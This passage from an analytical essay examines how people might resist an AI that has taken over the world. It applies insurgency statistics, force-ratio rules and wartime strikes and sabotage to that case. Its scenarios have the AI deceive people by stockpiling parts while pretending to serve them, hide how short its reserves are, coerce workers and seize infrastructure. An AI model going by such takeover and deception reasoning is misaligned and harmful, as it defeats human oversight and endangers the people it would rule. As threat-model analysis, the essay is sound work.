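Some researchers expect people to lose this kind of leverage without any takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people keep economies and governments roughly in line with their interests both deliberately, by voting, boycotting and striking, and without trying, because these institutions cannot function without their work. Wages and other payments for labor make up about 60 percent of US output. States that needed taxpayers, educated workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, whose governments rely on oil revenue, need their citizens less and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal.

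Kulveit and colleagues think AI could make every state less dependent on its people. Taxes on AI profits would replace taxes on wages, and automated police and armies would replace people who might refuse an order. Competition could cause this even if no AI system planned it. Companies that insisted on human workers would lose business to those that didn't, and governments that relied on human officials and soldiers would worry about falling behind their rivals. If AI systems then seized control, people would already have lost most of the leverage that Sharp attributes to them.

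Governments pay retired people pensions without needing their work. This looks like a counterexample, but the retired can vote, and working people still count the votes, staff the courts and serve in the police. It is unclear how long pensions would last if machines did these jobs. Another objection is that governments could share out the wealth AI creates. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this would weaken people's position by making them depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them.

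*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Building more capable AI takes customers, investment and political calm, and mass unemployment could disrupt all three. Progress might then stall while AI systems still needed human workers. Automation would also have to reach every kind of work to remove people's leverage completely. If it replaced office workers but not miners or power line workers, those who remained might gain leverage.

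### What an AI occupier would still need

These theories give a ruler five possible needs, which do not apply equally to a dependent, a partly automated and a self-sufficient AI.

| What rulers have needed | Dependent AI | Partly automated AI | Self-sufficient AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informants | Yes, beyond the reach of its sensors | Yes, mainly at scattered work sites | Only if people out of its sight can hurt it |
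| Legitimacy | Useful with a large workforce | Useful in the trades it still needs | No |
| Taxes | Goods and work, but not money | Goods it can't make, but not money | No |
| Labor | Yes, and soon | Yes, once equipment wears out | No |
| Soldiers who might refuse | Yes, unless it has enough armed machines | Yes, unless it has enough armed machines | No |

Informants mattered in Malaya partly because searching was slow. In 1952 it took 7,000 man-hours of patrolling to see one insurgent. Cameras, phone records and drones might find many people without a neighbor's help, though they would reveal less about what people planned in a room with no devices. An occupier that could track everyone's movements might still need an informer to learn who was organizing a strike.

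Legitimacy is useful to a ruler mainly because people who accept his rule need less watching. An AI that needed tens of millions of workers would have the same reason as any government to try to be liked, since resentful repair crews do bad work. It might gain acceptance by keeping the hospitals open, or by ruling through a human government that people already trusted. If it needed only a thousand workers in a guarded compound, it could rely on force. Galula's last rule suggests that fear and the expectation that the AI would win might be enough in either case.

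Refusing to pay taxes would probably be the least effective form of resistance. Governments collect money to buy goods and labor, but an AI that controlled the banks could credit itself with any sum. Farmers could still cause trouble by refusing to accept the AI's money for their grain, since it would need the grain to feed its workers.

The definitions of the three cases determine the AI's need for human labor, but not how that need changes over time. Mao wanted a long war because he expected China to grow stronger as it went on. A partly automated AI could use a long war to build robots, and would then need people less each year. Unless the resistance could slow that work, delay would favor the AI.

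A dependent AI with enough armed drones could do without human soldiers but still need electricians, because a drone that can shoot may be unable to repair a transformer. Kulveit and colleagues count the discretion of police and soldiers among the main checks on governments, and this AI would not be subject to it. The drones would still need mechanics, who could refuse to service them. But mechanics work far from the crowds that the drones attack, which may make them less likely to refuse, and Berkowitz's doubts about electricians would apply to them too.

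### When a strike can succeed

The outcome of a strike depends partly on whose reserves run out first. Suppose the occupier can keep going for R months without the strikers' work, and the strikers can live for S months without what the occupier supplies. Suppose also that replacement labor, human or robotic, takes L months to arrive. The strike can succeed only if R is smaller than both S and L.

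If strikers have two months of food and an occupier has twelve months of spare parts, the occupier can win without using force by waiting for the food to run out. If those supplies are reversed, the occupier runs out of parts while the strikers still have ten months of food, unless it has replaced the strikers by then. If it can train new crews in six weeks, the strike fails even though the strikers still have plenty of food.

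Either side can make its stock last longer by drawing on another supply. If that supply covers a fraction f of what the side uses, a stock that would last T months by itself lasts T/(1 − f) months. In the first example, strikers who grew half their food would last 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 months, still far short of the twelve months covered by the spare parts. To outlast the spare parts, they would have to grow more than five-sixths of their food. This calculation quantifies Martin's remark that communities able to feed and shelter themselves are in a better position to resist.

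By the same formula, the occupier in the second example could hold out longer. If a third of the workers ignored the strike and kept a third of the parts coming, its two-month stock of parts would last three months. If it instead switched off three-quarters of its computers and wear fell in proportion, the stock would last eight months. The strikers could still win in either case with twelve months of food, but six months of food would no longer be enough if the occupier switched off the computers.

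Real production doesn't shrink so smoothly, and a few specialists could perhaps stop a whole factory by staying at home. That would favor the strikers if the specialists joined them, but it would favor the occupier if the occupier had to pay or threaten only those few to win them over. Hazelton's governments dealt with rival elites in much the same way.

A strike that meets the condition could still fail. The occupier could seize the strikers' food, as the British controlled food in Malaya, or kill some strikers to frighten the rest back to work. The strikers might depend on the electricity they had stopped producing. They would also need to know how large the occupier's stock was. If they believed it held one month of parts when it held twelve, they could begin a strike they had no chance of winning. An occupier that knew its stock was low would have good reason to hide this, or to offer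 concessions before anyone found out.

### The size of the need

No theory of power can provide R or L for an actual AI occupier. Galula and Sharp could assume that a ruler needs people, because every ruler they studied was human and governed through other humans. How much an AI would need people depends on details such as how often its power plants break down, which parts its robots can make, and how quickly it could teach an untrained person to do a lineman's job. Even good estimates for today's equipment might not hold for an AI that had prepared, for example by stocking years of spare parts in the name of reliability while it was still pretending to serve people. Strikers might not find out how long those parts would last until they ran out.

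## Statistics of past insurgencies and civil resistance

Weak movements have beaten strong governments often enough for researchers to compare the winners with the losers. Most of the commonly quoted figures come from five datasets, which use different definitions of war and victory.

RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (2010), which Connable and Libicki wrote for the intelligence branch of the US Marine Corps, covers 89 insurgencies. *Paths to Victory* (2013), by another RAND team led by Christopher Paul, covers the insurgencies that had ended by then. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson went back to the Napoleonic period in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009). Ivan Arreguín-Toft compared wars in which one side was at least ten times as strong as the other in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001). Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared unarmed campaigns with armed ones in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011).

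| Dataset | Period | Cases | Scoring of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connable and Libicki | Mostly after 1945 | 89 | Government win, insurgent win, mixed, or still going on |
| Paul and colleagues | 1944–2010 | 71 | Government win or loss |
| Lyall and Wilson | 1800–2005 | 286 | Government win, draw or loss |
| Arreguín-Toft | 1800–1998 | About 200 | Win or loss for the stronger side |
| Chenoweth and Stephan | 1900–2006 | 323 | Success if the campaign helped bring about its full stated goal within a year of its peak |

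How researchers score settlements can greatly change the success rate they find for insurgencies. Suppose insurgents win 10 wars outright, lose 10, and settle another 20 for part of what they wanted. Their success rate is 50 percent if researchers exclude the settlements, 25 percent if they count them as failures, and 75 percent if they count them as successes. People under an AI occupier might welcome a settlement that left them a region or their food supply, so the strictest definition of winning may not be the right one for them.

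### Time, terrain and organization

The median insurgency in RAND's 89 cases lasted ten years. The violence usually ended quickly when insurgents won, but when they lost, it faded slowly, typically until about the sixteenth year, and several years could pass before either side realized the war was over. Connable and Libicki also found that governments did slightly better the longer a war went on, although the relationship was weak. This contradicts the common belief that insurgents win simply by surviving.

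Surviving still has some value, because a movement that can lie low for years may later be able to exploit an accident or a quarrel among its rulers. Peru's Shining Path guerrillas reappeared after the government seemed to have beaten them.

Insurgents rarely won in urbanized or middle-income countries, and unified hierarchies did better than fragmented networks. Both findings are discouraging. More than half of humanity now lives in towns and cities, and a hierarchy has to pass orders down and reports up, which an occupier that monitors communications could trace. People might have to organize more loosely for safety, even though looser groups have done worse.

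Insurgents who used terror against civilians also tended to lose, while groups that avoided killing bystanders had a marked advantage. If an AI depended on human labor, the easiest targets for angry insurgents would be its workers, many of whom would have no other way to eat. Attacking them would repeat a tactic associated with defeat and frighten the people whose refusal to work could harm the AI most.

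### Sponsors, sanctuary and supplies

Help from another government is among the best predictors of an insurgent victory. Insurgents with a state sponsor won two in three wars that ended in a clear decision, but only one in five when the sponsor withdrew completely, as in the Greek civil war of the 1940s. Connable and Libicki call this one of their most robust findings, though they warn that all their results are correlations. For example, a sponsor may withdraw because the insurgents are already losing.

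If an AI ruled only one country, neighboring governments could sponsor the resistance, but if it ruled the world, no foreign government would be left to send money, weapons or trainers. The only possible sponsor would then be a rival AI, which might abandon the resistance as soon as it made peace. The one-in-five figure still can't serve as an estimate for a worldwide resistance, because a movement that loses its sponsor has built its army around that sponsor's supplies, while one that never had a sponsor must have found other ways to survive.

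Insurgents did better when a neighboring country voluntarily gave them sanctuary, a place to rest and train out of the enemy's reach. Sanctuary inside their own country was perhaps as valuable, and it is the only kind that could exist under a worldwide occupier. Armies have often stopped at a border because crossing it would have meant war with another state. A mountain valley that an AI occupier had left alone would have no such protection, and people there would be safe only until it became worth searching.

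Insurgents also need recruits, money and equipment, which Paul's team calls tangible support. *Victory has a thousand fathers* (2010), the team's first study, covered 30 insurgencies and found that a government's ability to cut off this support predicted its success better than any other single factor, including popular support. The team later extended the study to 71 cases. According to Paul's article in The Strategist, *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (2013), three things were present in every government victory: cutting tangible support, commitment to winning, and the flexibility to adapt when the insurgents changed their methods.

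An AI occupier would probably score well on all three. It could stop payments and deliveries from one place, it would have no corrupt ministers prolonging the war for profit, and it could revise its methods overnight. The resistance's best hope would be supplies that never pass through a network, such as food from a relative's farm, but these can sustain a small movement more easily than a large one.

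Paul's team also scored each war on 15 good and 11 bad factors and practices, all weighted equally. *Counterinsurgency Scorecard* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013) reports that the balance of good and bad separated every government win from every loss across all 71 cases. But the researchers knew who had won each war when they drew up the list and judged each government's conduct. Testing the scorecard would require scoring later wars before they end. The perfect fit is better evidence that good practices tend to occur together than that anyone could have predicted all 71 outcomes.

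### Mechanized armies

States usually defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century, but did so less and less often in the twentieth. Lyall and Wilson attribute this change to the mechanization of armies. Nineteenth-century armies marched on foot and bought or stole food from villages, so their soldiers learned who lived there and who had recently arrived. After the First World War, armies increasingly traveled in vehicles and brought their own fuel and rations. Their soldiers met fewer villagers and learned less about them, so they had more trouble telling guerrillas from farmers and were more likely to punish the wrong people.

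To test its explanation, "Rage Against the Machines" compares two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. One relied heavily on armored vehicles, while the other worked much more on foot and was better at collecting information and using force selectively. The divisions served in different parts of Iraq, but they belonged to the same army in the same war. That makes the comparison less affected by other changes over the two centuries, when colonized peoples organized national movements, cheap automatic rifles spread, and the superpowers armed each other's enemies.

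An army of drones and robots would be the most mechanized in history, with no soldiers eating in villages or talking to the people there. But if Lyall and Wilson are right that losing information weakened modern armies, an AI occupier might have this problem only where its sensors don't reach.

Arreguín-Toft found that the weaker side won about 12 percent of very unequal wars in the first half of the nineteenth century and 55 percent in the second half of the twentieth. He attributes the change to strategy. A direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight. The weak side's indirect approach is guerrilla war, and the strong side's is what he calls barbarism, the deliberate harming of civilians. The stronger side won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same kind of approach, but the weaker side won 63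 percent of those in which the approaches differed, as when a conventional army fought guerrillas.

Most of that advantage comes from delay. A strong state expects a quick victory, and when guerrillas prevent one, voters or generals at home lose patience. An AI occupier would have no voters, and it could respond to guerrilla war with barbarism if its goals allowed. Arreguín-Toft thinks barbarism can win a war but make the peace hard to keep, which would be a problem for an AI that depended on people.

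### Campaigns without weapons

Chenoweth and Stephan studied 323 campaigns to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. They found that 53 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns had the largest advantage against a country's own government and only a slight one against foreign occupiers. An AI occupier seems closer to a foreign one, since it has no family or neighbors among the people it rules.

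Participation was the best predictor of success. Unarmed movements attract more people because joining is less dangerous and needs no training. Police and soldiers are likely to know someone in a large crowd, which makes them reluctant to fire and leads some to change sides. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*, reporting Chenoweth's later work, adds that security forces are less likely to shoot unarmed people.

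A worldwide AI occupier would still face large numbers of people, if it had left them alive, but their numbers would no longer have all the same effects, because armed machines have no relatives in the crowd to make them hesitate to fire. Loyalty could still waver among human police, informers and technicians, which is one reason an occupier might prefer to do without them. Connable and Libicki distinguish desertion, when a soldier or official runs away, from defection, when he joins the enemy. They advise tracking the two separately because a deserter may just have gone home for the harvest. A technician who deserted an AI's power station would deprive it of his labor, but the resistance would gain his knowledge only if he defected. Where neither desertion nor defection was possible, a crowd could hurt the occupier only by stopping work.

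Chenoweth also observed that almost no campaign failed once 3.5 percent of a country's population took an active part at its peak. Of the world's 8.2 billion people, 3.5 percent is about 287 million. But the rule has exceptions, including Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, and Chenoweth has warned activists against treating it as a guarantee. It would be a particularly poor guide to resistance against an AI occupier with automated police, because such crowds worked partly by influencing the human police who had to face them.

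Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Their success rate reached about 65 percent in the 1990s but has been below 34 percent since 2010, according to Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020). Violent revolutions have done worse, with only 8 percent succeeding. *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay, 2022), the most recent major update of the dataset, covers campaigns from 1945 to 2013 year by year and dates the decline of nonviolent ones from 2001. It also confirms that nonviolent campaigns involve far fewer deaths, relative to population, than armed ones.

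Several things may explain the decline. Average participation at a campaign's peak fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent after 2010. Chenoweth and Shay found that protesters on the edges of nonviolent campaigns now commit violence more often, which can give a government an excuse to shoot. In an article summarized by Waging Nonviolence (2017), Chenoweth attributes part of the change to rulers becoming more skilled at responding to such movements. An AI occupier could start with what those rulers had learned and with the research on why their opponents failed.

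### Shelling in Chechnya and bombing in Vietnam

*Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall, 2009) found that Russian artillery fire in Chechnya from 2000 to 2005 reduced insurgent attacks by 24 percent in shelled villages relative to similar villages that were not shelled. The study matched the two groups and counted attacks before and after the shelling. Some of the shelling was close to random, and soldiers sometimes fired while drunk. The result runs against the expectation that indiscriminate violence creates rebels, which follows from Kalyvas's claim that random killing gives people no reason to cooperate.

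Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas reached the opposite conclusion in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011). They used American records that rated the government's control over thousands of hamlets in 1969, and compared bombed hamlets with unbombed ones. Bombing shifted control toward the Viet Cong insurgents. Bombers may have picked hamlets that the government was already losing, so the researchers tried several statistical methods to account for this, and the result held.

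Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin found a cleaner test in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018). An American military computer combined many answers about each hamlet into a security score and rounded it to a grade, which influenced where American aircraft bombed. Two hamlets with nearly identical scores could therefore receive different grades. Hamlets that were bombed more because of this rounding later saw more insurgent activity, which considerably strengthens the Vietnam side of the argument.

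The studies measured different outcomes, attacks and rebel control, and a village can come under the rebels' control even while launching fewer attacks. The Viet Cong also had an organization that could recruit and govern angry villagers, while many Chechen villagers had by then lived through two wars and may have had no such organization within reach. If that explains the different results, an AI occupier's brutality would backfire mainly where an organized resistance already existed.

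Paul, Clarke and Grill (2012) suggest another way to reconcile such findings in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008*. They divided each war into phases and concluded that governments relying on repression often won individual phases but usually lost the war. Resistance to a human government often resumes after the quiet years that follow a crackdown. An AI whose infrastructure was already partly automated might need only one long quiet phase to become self-sufficient, and it would then be unlikely to lose later phases.

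None of these studies covers a ruler willing to kill everyone. The Russian and American forces wanted a population left to govern, and most of the people they shelled or bombed survived and could choose a side.

### Twenty per thousand

A counterinsurgency rule of thumb for human forces offers a starting point for estimating how many machines an AI would need to occupy the world. The rule goes back to James Quinlivan of RAND, who pointed out in 1995 that Britain had used about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants in Malaya and Northern Ireland. The 2006 American counterinsurgency field manual recommended 20 to 25 and described 20 as a common minimum, but cautioned against any fixed ratio.

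For a world population of 8.2 billion, the rule gives

8,200,000,000 × 20/1,000 = 164,000,000 units,

or 205 million at the higher figure. Karnofsky's 300 million AI copies would be more than enough in number, but each would need a body to stand guard at a crossroads. The total would shrink if machines worked longer hours. With a soldier on duty for 8 hours a day and a robot for 20, some 66 million robots could cover the same shifts.

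The occupier also wouldn't have to guard everybody. If it needed 50 million workers and ignored people who didn't interfere, it would need a million units under the rule to control those workers, or twenty for a compound of a thousand.

The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) describes an analysis of 42 insurgencies by the US Army's Center for Army Analysis, which put the minimum much lower, at 2.8 soldiers per 1,000 residents, rising with the level of violence. Applied to the whole world, this gives 23 million units, a seventh of the number required at 20 per 1,000. According to Small Wars Journal, the American joint manual of 2009 omitted the figure of 20, and the revised manuals of 2013 and 2014 gave no benchmarks for troop numbers.

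Jeffrey Friedman's *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011) is the most thorough test of the idea that governments need 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants to defeat an insurgency. It uses data on 171 campaigns since the First World War. Governments with more troops per inhabitant did somewhat better, which agrees with the other studies that the Dupuy Institute reviewed. But Friedman found no support for a threshold at 20 per 1,000, and troop density by itself did little to predict who would win, partly because governments send more troops to wars that are going badly.

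The figure of 164 million is therefore only a rough indication of scale. An AI occupier would not fail just because it had only 100 million armed machines, and even with 200 million it could lose control of a region where it didn't have enough mechanics or information.

### Missing cases and missing opponents

Every dataset has a minimum size for the conflicts it includes. Chenoweth and Stephan, for example, counted only campaigns with at least a thousand participants, which leaves out small groups that the police broke up after a few meetings. Suppose that 100 movements start, governments crush 60 of them before they are large enough to be counted, and 16 of the remaining 40 succeed. The published success rate would be 40 percent, although only 16 percent of all the movements succeeded. An occupier with better surveillance than any past police force would probably crush more movements at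 that early stage, so the published rates may be most misleading for resistance against AI.

Averages are also a poor guide to a single conflict. Connable and Libicki call it a fallacy to predict how one insurgency will end from what is generally true of 89 insurgencies. A worldwide occupation would be one case, with one opponent that could apply what it learned in one country to another within hours. If resistance movements in fifty countries each had a one-in-four chance of defeating a separate government, some would almost certainly win. Against copies of the same AI system, they might all fail for the same reason or all succeed because of the same flaw.

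Above all, the losers in these datasets were human, and many could withdraw to a home country. France survived the loss of Algeria. The United States left Vietnam because the war had become unpopular with voters whose own towns were never in danger. A worldwide AI occupier would have no home country to withdraw to, so it would be more like a government defending its own capital. It could still abandon a region that wasn't worth the resources needed to hold it, but it would have less reason to if the region contained a chip factory it couldn't replace.

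## Strikes and sabotage under occupation, and their cost

Datasets of past campaigns record who won, but seldom how much a campaign harmed the people it was meant to free. Four well-known episodes from the Ruhr, Norway, France and the Netherlands show this harm more clearly. In each, people stopped or destroyed something an occupying army wanted, and everywhere but in Norway, they depended on it too.

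### The Ruhr in 1923

On January 11, 1923, French and Belgian troops marched into the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel district, because Germany had repeatedly failed to pay the reparations it owed under the Treaty of Versailles. The troops meant to collect coal and other goods themselves. Germany told railwaymen, miners and officials there to refuse to cooperate, hoping that the troops would leave if they got no coal. The government paid the wages of those who stopped work.

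For some months France received far less coal than Germany had been delivering before the invasion. The occupiers responded by bringing in their own railway staff, expelling more than 100,000 officials, railwaymen and family members, and cutting the district off from the rest of Germany. By one estimate, 137 civilians died.

The German government paid for the resistance largely by printing money, which made an already serious inflation much worse. A dollar bought about 18,000 marks in January and 4.2 trillion in November. In August about 3.5 million German workers went on strike against their own government over prices and the policy of resistance itself, and Chancellor Wilhelm Cuno resigned. His successor called off the resistance in September, and the mine owners soon agreed to resume deliveries. The troops left in August 1925, after an international settlement called the Dawes Plan lowered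 Germany's annual payments.

The Ruhr strikers had an advantage few others have had, because most of their country was unoccupied and its government was paying them. The money still became worthless before the occupiers gave up. An AI occupier that ran the banks could stop strike pay on the first day.

### Heavy water in Norway

Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and German physicists wanted it for a nuclear reactor. Nearly all of their supply came from Vemork in southern Norway, where a hydroelectric plant produced it as a by-product of making fertilizer. In November 1942, the British tried to attack the plant with glider troops, but the attempt failed and 41 people died. On February 28, 1943, a small team of Norwegians trained in Britain destroyed the stock and the production equipment without killing anyone.

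The plant was producing again within months. An American air raid that November killed about 20 Norwegian civilians, and the Germans decided to move the remaining heavy water to Germany. On February 20, 1944, Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing 14 Norwegians and 4 Germans.

The sabotage achieved its immediate aim, since German physicists never had enough heavy water for a working reactor. Its effect on the war is less certain, because the German program was small by then and most historians doubt it could have produced a bomb before Germany's defeat.

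The harm to the population was low compared with the other cases, mainly because almost nobody in Norway needed heavy water. Sabotage of things that people did need had been less welcome there. The Past's *Resistance*, an article about Halik Kochanski's history of the European underground, recounts that after an agent of British intelligence destroyed a bridge in 1940, a group of prominent Norwegians publicly warned saboteurs not to endanger civilians.

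### French railways in June 1944

French railway workers and resistance groups prepared with Allied agents to delay German troops sent against the Normandy landings. By the usual count, they cut the railway network in about 950 places on the night of June 5, out of 1,050 planned. The 2nd SS Panzer, an armored division, took more than two weeks to reach the front from southwestern France, a journey its commanders might have hoped to make in a few days.

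Sabotage was only one reason for the delay. Allied aircraft had been bombing railway yards and bridges for months, tanks broke down on the roads, and the division spent part of the time hunting resistance fighters. Its soldiers hanged 99 men in Tulle on June 9 and murdered more than 600 people in the village of Oradour-sur-Glane the next day. History Today's *Resistance Movements* says sabotage in France was more effective than bombing. That may be right, but their effects are hard to separate when both hit the same network in the same weeks.

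French sabotage of the railways was valuable because it delayed trains while an Allied army was landing and could use the time. German crews could repair broken track, often within days. Without the landings, the French would have risked the same reprisals just to make some trains late.

### The Dutch railway strike and the Hunger Winter

In early September 1944, the Dutch expected to be free within days. On September 5, people celebrated in the streets after the radio wrongly reported that the Allies had reached the town of Breda. On September 17, as Allied paratroopers landed near Arnhem, the Dutch government in exile in London called a railway strike to hinder German troop movements. Some 30,000 railway workers stopped work. Many went into hiding, and the government arranged their pay through an underground bank.

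The Allied offensive failed at Arnhem, and the western Netherlands remained under occupation until May 1945. The Germans brought in their own railwaymen and were soon running the military trains they needed most, but they had no reason to run trains for Dutch civilians. During the winter, official rations in the western cities fell to starvation levels, and women walked or cycled into the countryside to trade their belongings for potatoes. Between 20,000 and 22,000 people died in the famine, which the Dutch call the Hunger Winter.

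The strike was one of several causes.

| Cause | What it took away | When |
|---|---|---|
| Railway strike | Dutch trains, which carried food and coal to the west | September 1944 to May 1945 |
| German embargo | Food shipments to the west, including those by barge | About six weeks in the autumn, when the cities should have been stocking up |
| Winter | The waterways, which froze | Several weeks around January 1945 |
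| Fighting and German seizures | Coal from the south, which now lay behind the Allied lines, as well as barges, trucks, fuel and flooded farmland | September 1944 to May 1945 |

Nobody can simply divide the deaths among these causes, because each made the others more damaging. Barges could have replaced many of the trains if the Germans had not imposed the embargo at harvest time and seized so many vessels. When the canals froze, trains could have taken over from the barges if there had been Dutch crews and enough coal. The Germans are responsible for the embargo, which they imposed to punish the strike, but anyone planning such a strike would have had to expect a reprisal of that kind.

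The government in exile had called the strike for a campaign it expected to be short. After the offensive failed, the strike hurt the Germans less each week as they organized their own trains, while the cities used up what food they had. The government still kept the strike going until the liberation.

### What occupiers extracted anyway

Most people in occupied Europe never went on strike or committed sabotage, and the occupiers took a great deal from them. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman examines the German occupations of western Europe in both world wars, the occupation of the Ruhr, Japan's empire and the Soviet sphere after 1945. He disputes the belief that modern nationalism turns every conquest into a quagmire, and finds that a ruthless occupier could usually profit from conquering an industrial society. He conservatively estimates that a conquered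 economy is worth half as much as a committed ally's. On that estimate, an occupier that seized a country with an economy as large as its own would increase its resources by half.

Liberman argues that economic development made people easier to exploit, because it gave the occupier more means of coercion and repression and gave the population stronger reasons to collaborate. An urban factory worker depends much more than a peasant with a field on wages, rations and coal that somebody else controls. The Netherlands fits this account, since its industrial production did not decline until after 1941, a year and a half into the occupation. A society running on digital payments and networked utilities would presumably give an AI occupier even more means of coercion.

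In Liberman's cases, conquest was unprofitable when the occupier lacked the will to exploit, cared more about strategic aims than profit, had taken an undeveloped country, or didn't have time for its investments to pay off. An AI occupier might have none of these limitations.

The economic historian Alan Milward reached similar conclusions about France. *The implicit theory of historical change* (Lynch and Guirao, 2011), a survey of his work, reports his calculation that Germany obtained goods and services from France worth about a quarter of the country's prewar gross national product. By late 1943 Germany was using 40 to 50 percent of French capacity. Later research by Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White confirmed that France was of great economic value to Germany.

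Milward judged organized resistance by what else the same people and resources could have done. His verdict was that it was "seldom effective" and "almost always too costly". His two exceptions were the sabotage of wolfram mining in France and the attack on the Norwegian heavy-water plant. Both deprived Germany of something that was strategically important and already scarce. (Wolfram is the ore of tungsten.)

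Milward attached more weight to the less dramatic decline in French workers' output, particularly in 1944, which he thought would eventually have made the occupation unsustainable. Occhino and his colleagues did not go that far. Falling output is also ambiguous evidence of resistance, because hungry people with worn-out machines work slowly even without a political purpose. The effect on the occupier is the same, but a resistance movement would need to know whether it could make output fall further.

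Conflicting German policies made things worse. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wanted French workers to produce for Germany in French factories, while Fritz Sauckel, the labor chief, wanted to send them to Germany. An AI occupier might avoid such a quarrel, and it might notice slow work sooner than a German inspector could, at least where it knew how long the job should take.

Milward's critics thought he had left out too much. The economist Charles Kindleberger asked how much of Germany's defeat was due to invasion and how much to the impossibility of holding down a conquered people. Another reviewer wanted him to calculate the cost of subjugation as carefully as the benefit of conquest. The French historian François Bédarida granted that the underground could not have destroyed Germany's war potential by itself, but argued that the military effects of resistance in such a war cannot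 be separated from the psychological and political ones. M. R. D. Foot, who had worked with the resistance as a British officer and later wrote its history, rated its contribution much more highly than Milward did. Lynch and Guirao point out that Milward invited some of this criticism by using one word for both organized resistance and dissent.

Milward made an exception for people facing annihilation, such as the Jews of Europe, for whom resistance could be the only conceivable strategy. He added that this gave it no strategic value. People under a self-sufficient AI whose goal was to kill them would be in the same position. Their resistance would be no more likely to succeed, but the losses it brought would no longer be a reason to avoid it.

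### Berlin without power

Two recent attacks in Berlin show what losing electricity does to a modern city in peacetime. In September 2025, arsonists cut power to about 50,000 households and businesses in the southeast of the city, some for about 60 hours. An anonymous letter named the target as the Adlershof technology park, which houses arms and technology companies.

The second attack, on January 3, 2026, burned power cables serving the southwestern district of Steglitz-Zehlendorf. *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (Frymark, 2026) reports that it affected 45,000 households, or about 100,000 people, along with more than 2,200 businesses and 74 care homes. The blackout was the city's longest since 1945. It lasted about four and a half days, according to the German disaster-prevention organization DKKV.

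The blackout cut off heating to many homes in very cold weather and affected several large hospitals, the German broadcaster DW reported. An 83-year-old woman died during the blackout, according to GCN (2026), though police were still investigating the circumstances. By January 6, the grid operator had reconnected all 74 care homes, while some 24,700 households were still waiting, according to Stromnetz Berlin's *Power supply restored to more households and businesses* (2026). An AI occupier that controlled the repairs could choose who waits, reconnecting its own computers first and care homes last.

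The far-left Vulkangruppe, or Volcano Group, claimed responsibility for the January attack. In a statement quoted by DW (2026), the group said its main target was the fossil fuel industry, pointed out that the blackout had struck affluent districts, and apologized to less affluent residents. By apologizing, the group tacitly admitted that it could not choose whom it harmed, since the same power cable supplies villas and nursing homes.

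The public reaction did little to help the group's cause. Frymark writes that much of the anger fell on the mayor, who had been playing tennis on the day of the attack and made false claims about the relief effort. The far-right party AfD benefited because it was the only party to organize help for residents. Federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation, and legislators were expected to tighten a planned law on protecting infrastructure. A similar attack under an AI occupier could likewise make people grateful to whoever restored the heating, even the occupier.

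### Threats against data centers

The attackers in Berlin were not resisting an AI occupier, and neither are the people who now threaten data centers online. The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) found that threats to sabotage data centers had multiplied over the previous year. The center, which studies security and extremism, surveyed online comments about new construction and did not count attacks.

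Their reasons mostly concern ordinary life. One of the most common themes was that people should destroy the data centers before losing their livelihoods to them. Others complained about water, noise, electricity bills or the wealth of technology executives. The researcher Mauro Lubrano, whom The Soufan Center cites, identifies three recurring themes in the longer history of anti-technology movements: fears that technology threatens human existence, people's material security, and their social ties and connection with nature.

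Such mixed opposition to AI would not readily become a resistance movement after a takeover. Someone who objects to high electricity bills might be content with an AI occupier that supplied cheap power. Opinion is divided even within one country. In polls cited in the report, 61 percent of Americans believed AI would destroy more jobs than it created, but about 79 percent thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others.

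The report's one example of actual damage comes from Nepal, where protesters with other grievances set fire to a data center in Kathmandu. It was not an AI data center, and the fire disrupted internet access across the country.

### Who runs out first

In most of these cases, people and their opponent used the same railways, power lines or coal, and the people ran short first. An occupier can usually take what remains. After September 1944, the Germans in the Netherlands had less transport, but they kept the trains and barges they wanted and left civilians with the shortage. They found replacement crews before the lack of trains could force them to give in.

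Resistance did more harm to the occupier than to the population when it targeted supplies that the occupier needed and the population could do without, such as heavy water and wolfram. An AI occupier would probably have such needs too, since it would depend on computer chips that people can survive without. But it could protect a few specialized supplies more closely than a whole railway network. And if it lost electricity from its own plants, it could take the electricity that had been going to towns.

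Resistance can also have better prospects when a short delay is enough. French saboteurs only had to slow the Germans during a few critical weeks, not outlast them. People resisting an AI could hope for something similar if another force, perhaps a rival AI, was about to act. The Dutch strike began with the same hope, and its consequences show the danger if that force doesn't arrive.

Substitutes prepared in advance can help people hold out longer, but in these cases they all had limits. Workers in the Ruhr received strike pay until the money lost its value. Public soup kitchens in Dutch cities could distribute only the food that was available. Berlin had too few emergency generators, as Frymark notes, but it also had hotels, soldiers and working hospitals a few kilometers away. Most people could survive four and a half days without power partly because the rest of the city still had it,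 whereas in a nationwide blackout they would have no district with power to go to.

Outside armies made more difference than any substitute. Britain trained the Norwegian saboteurs, and the French delays mattered because of the Allied landings. In the last days of the war, British and American aircraft dropped about 11,000 tonnes of food for some three million Dutch people, less than 4 kilograms each. The aircraft could do this safely because the Germans had agreed to a truce, so even this help depended partly on the occupier's consent.

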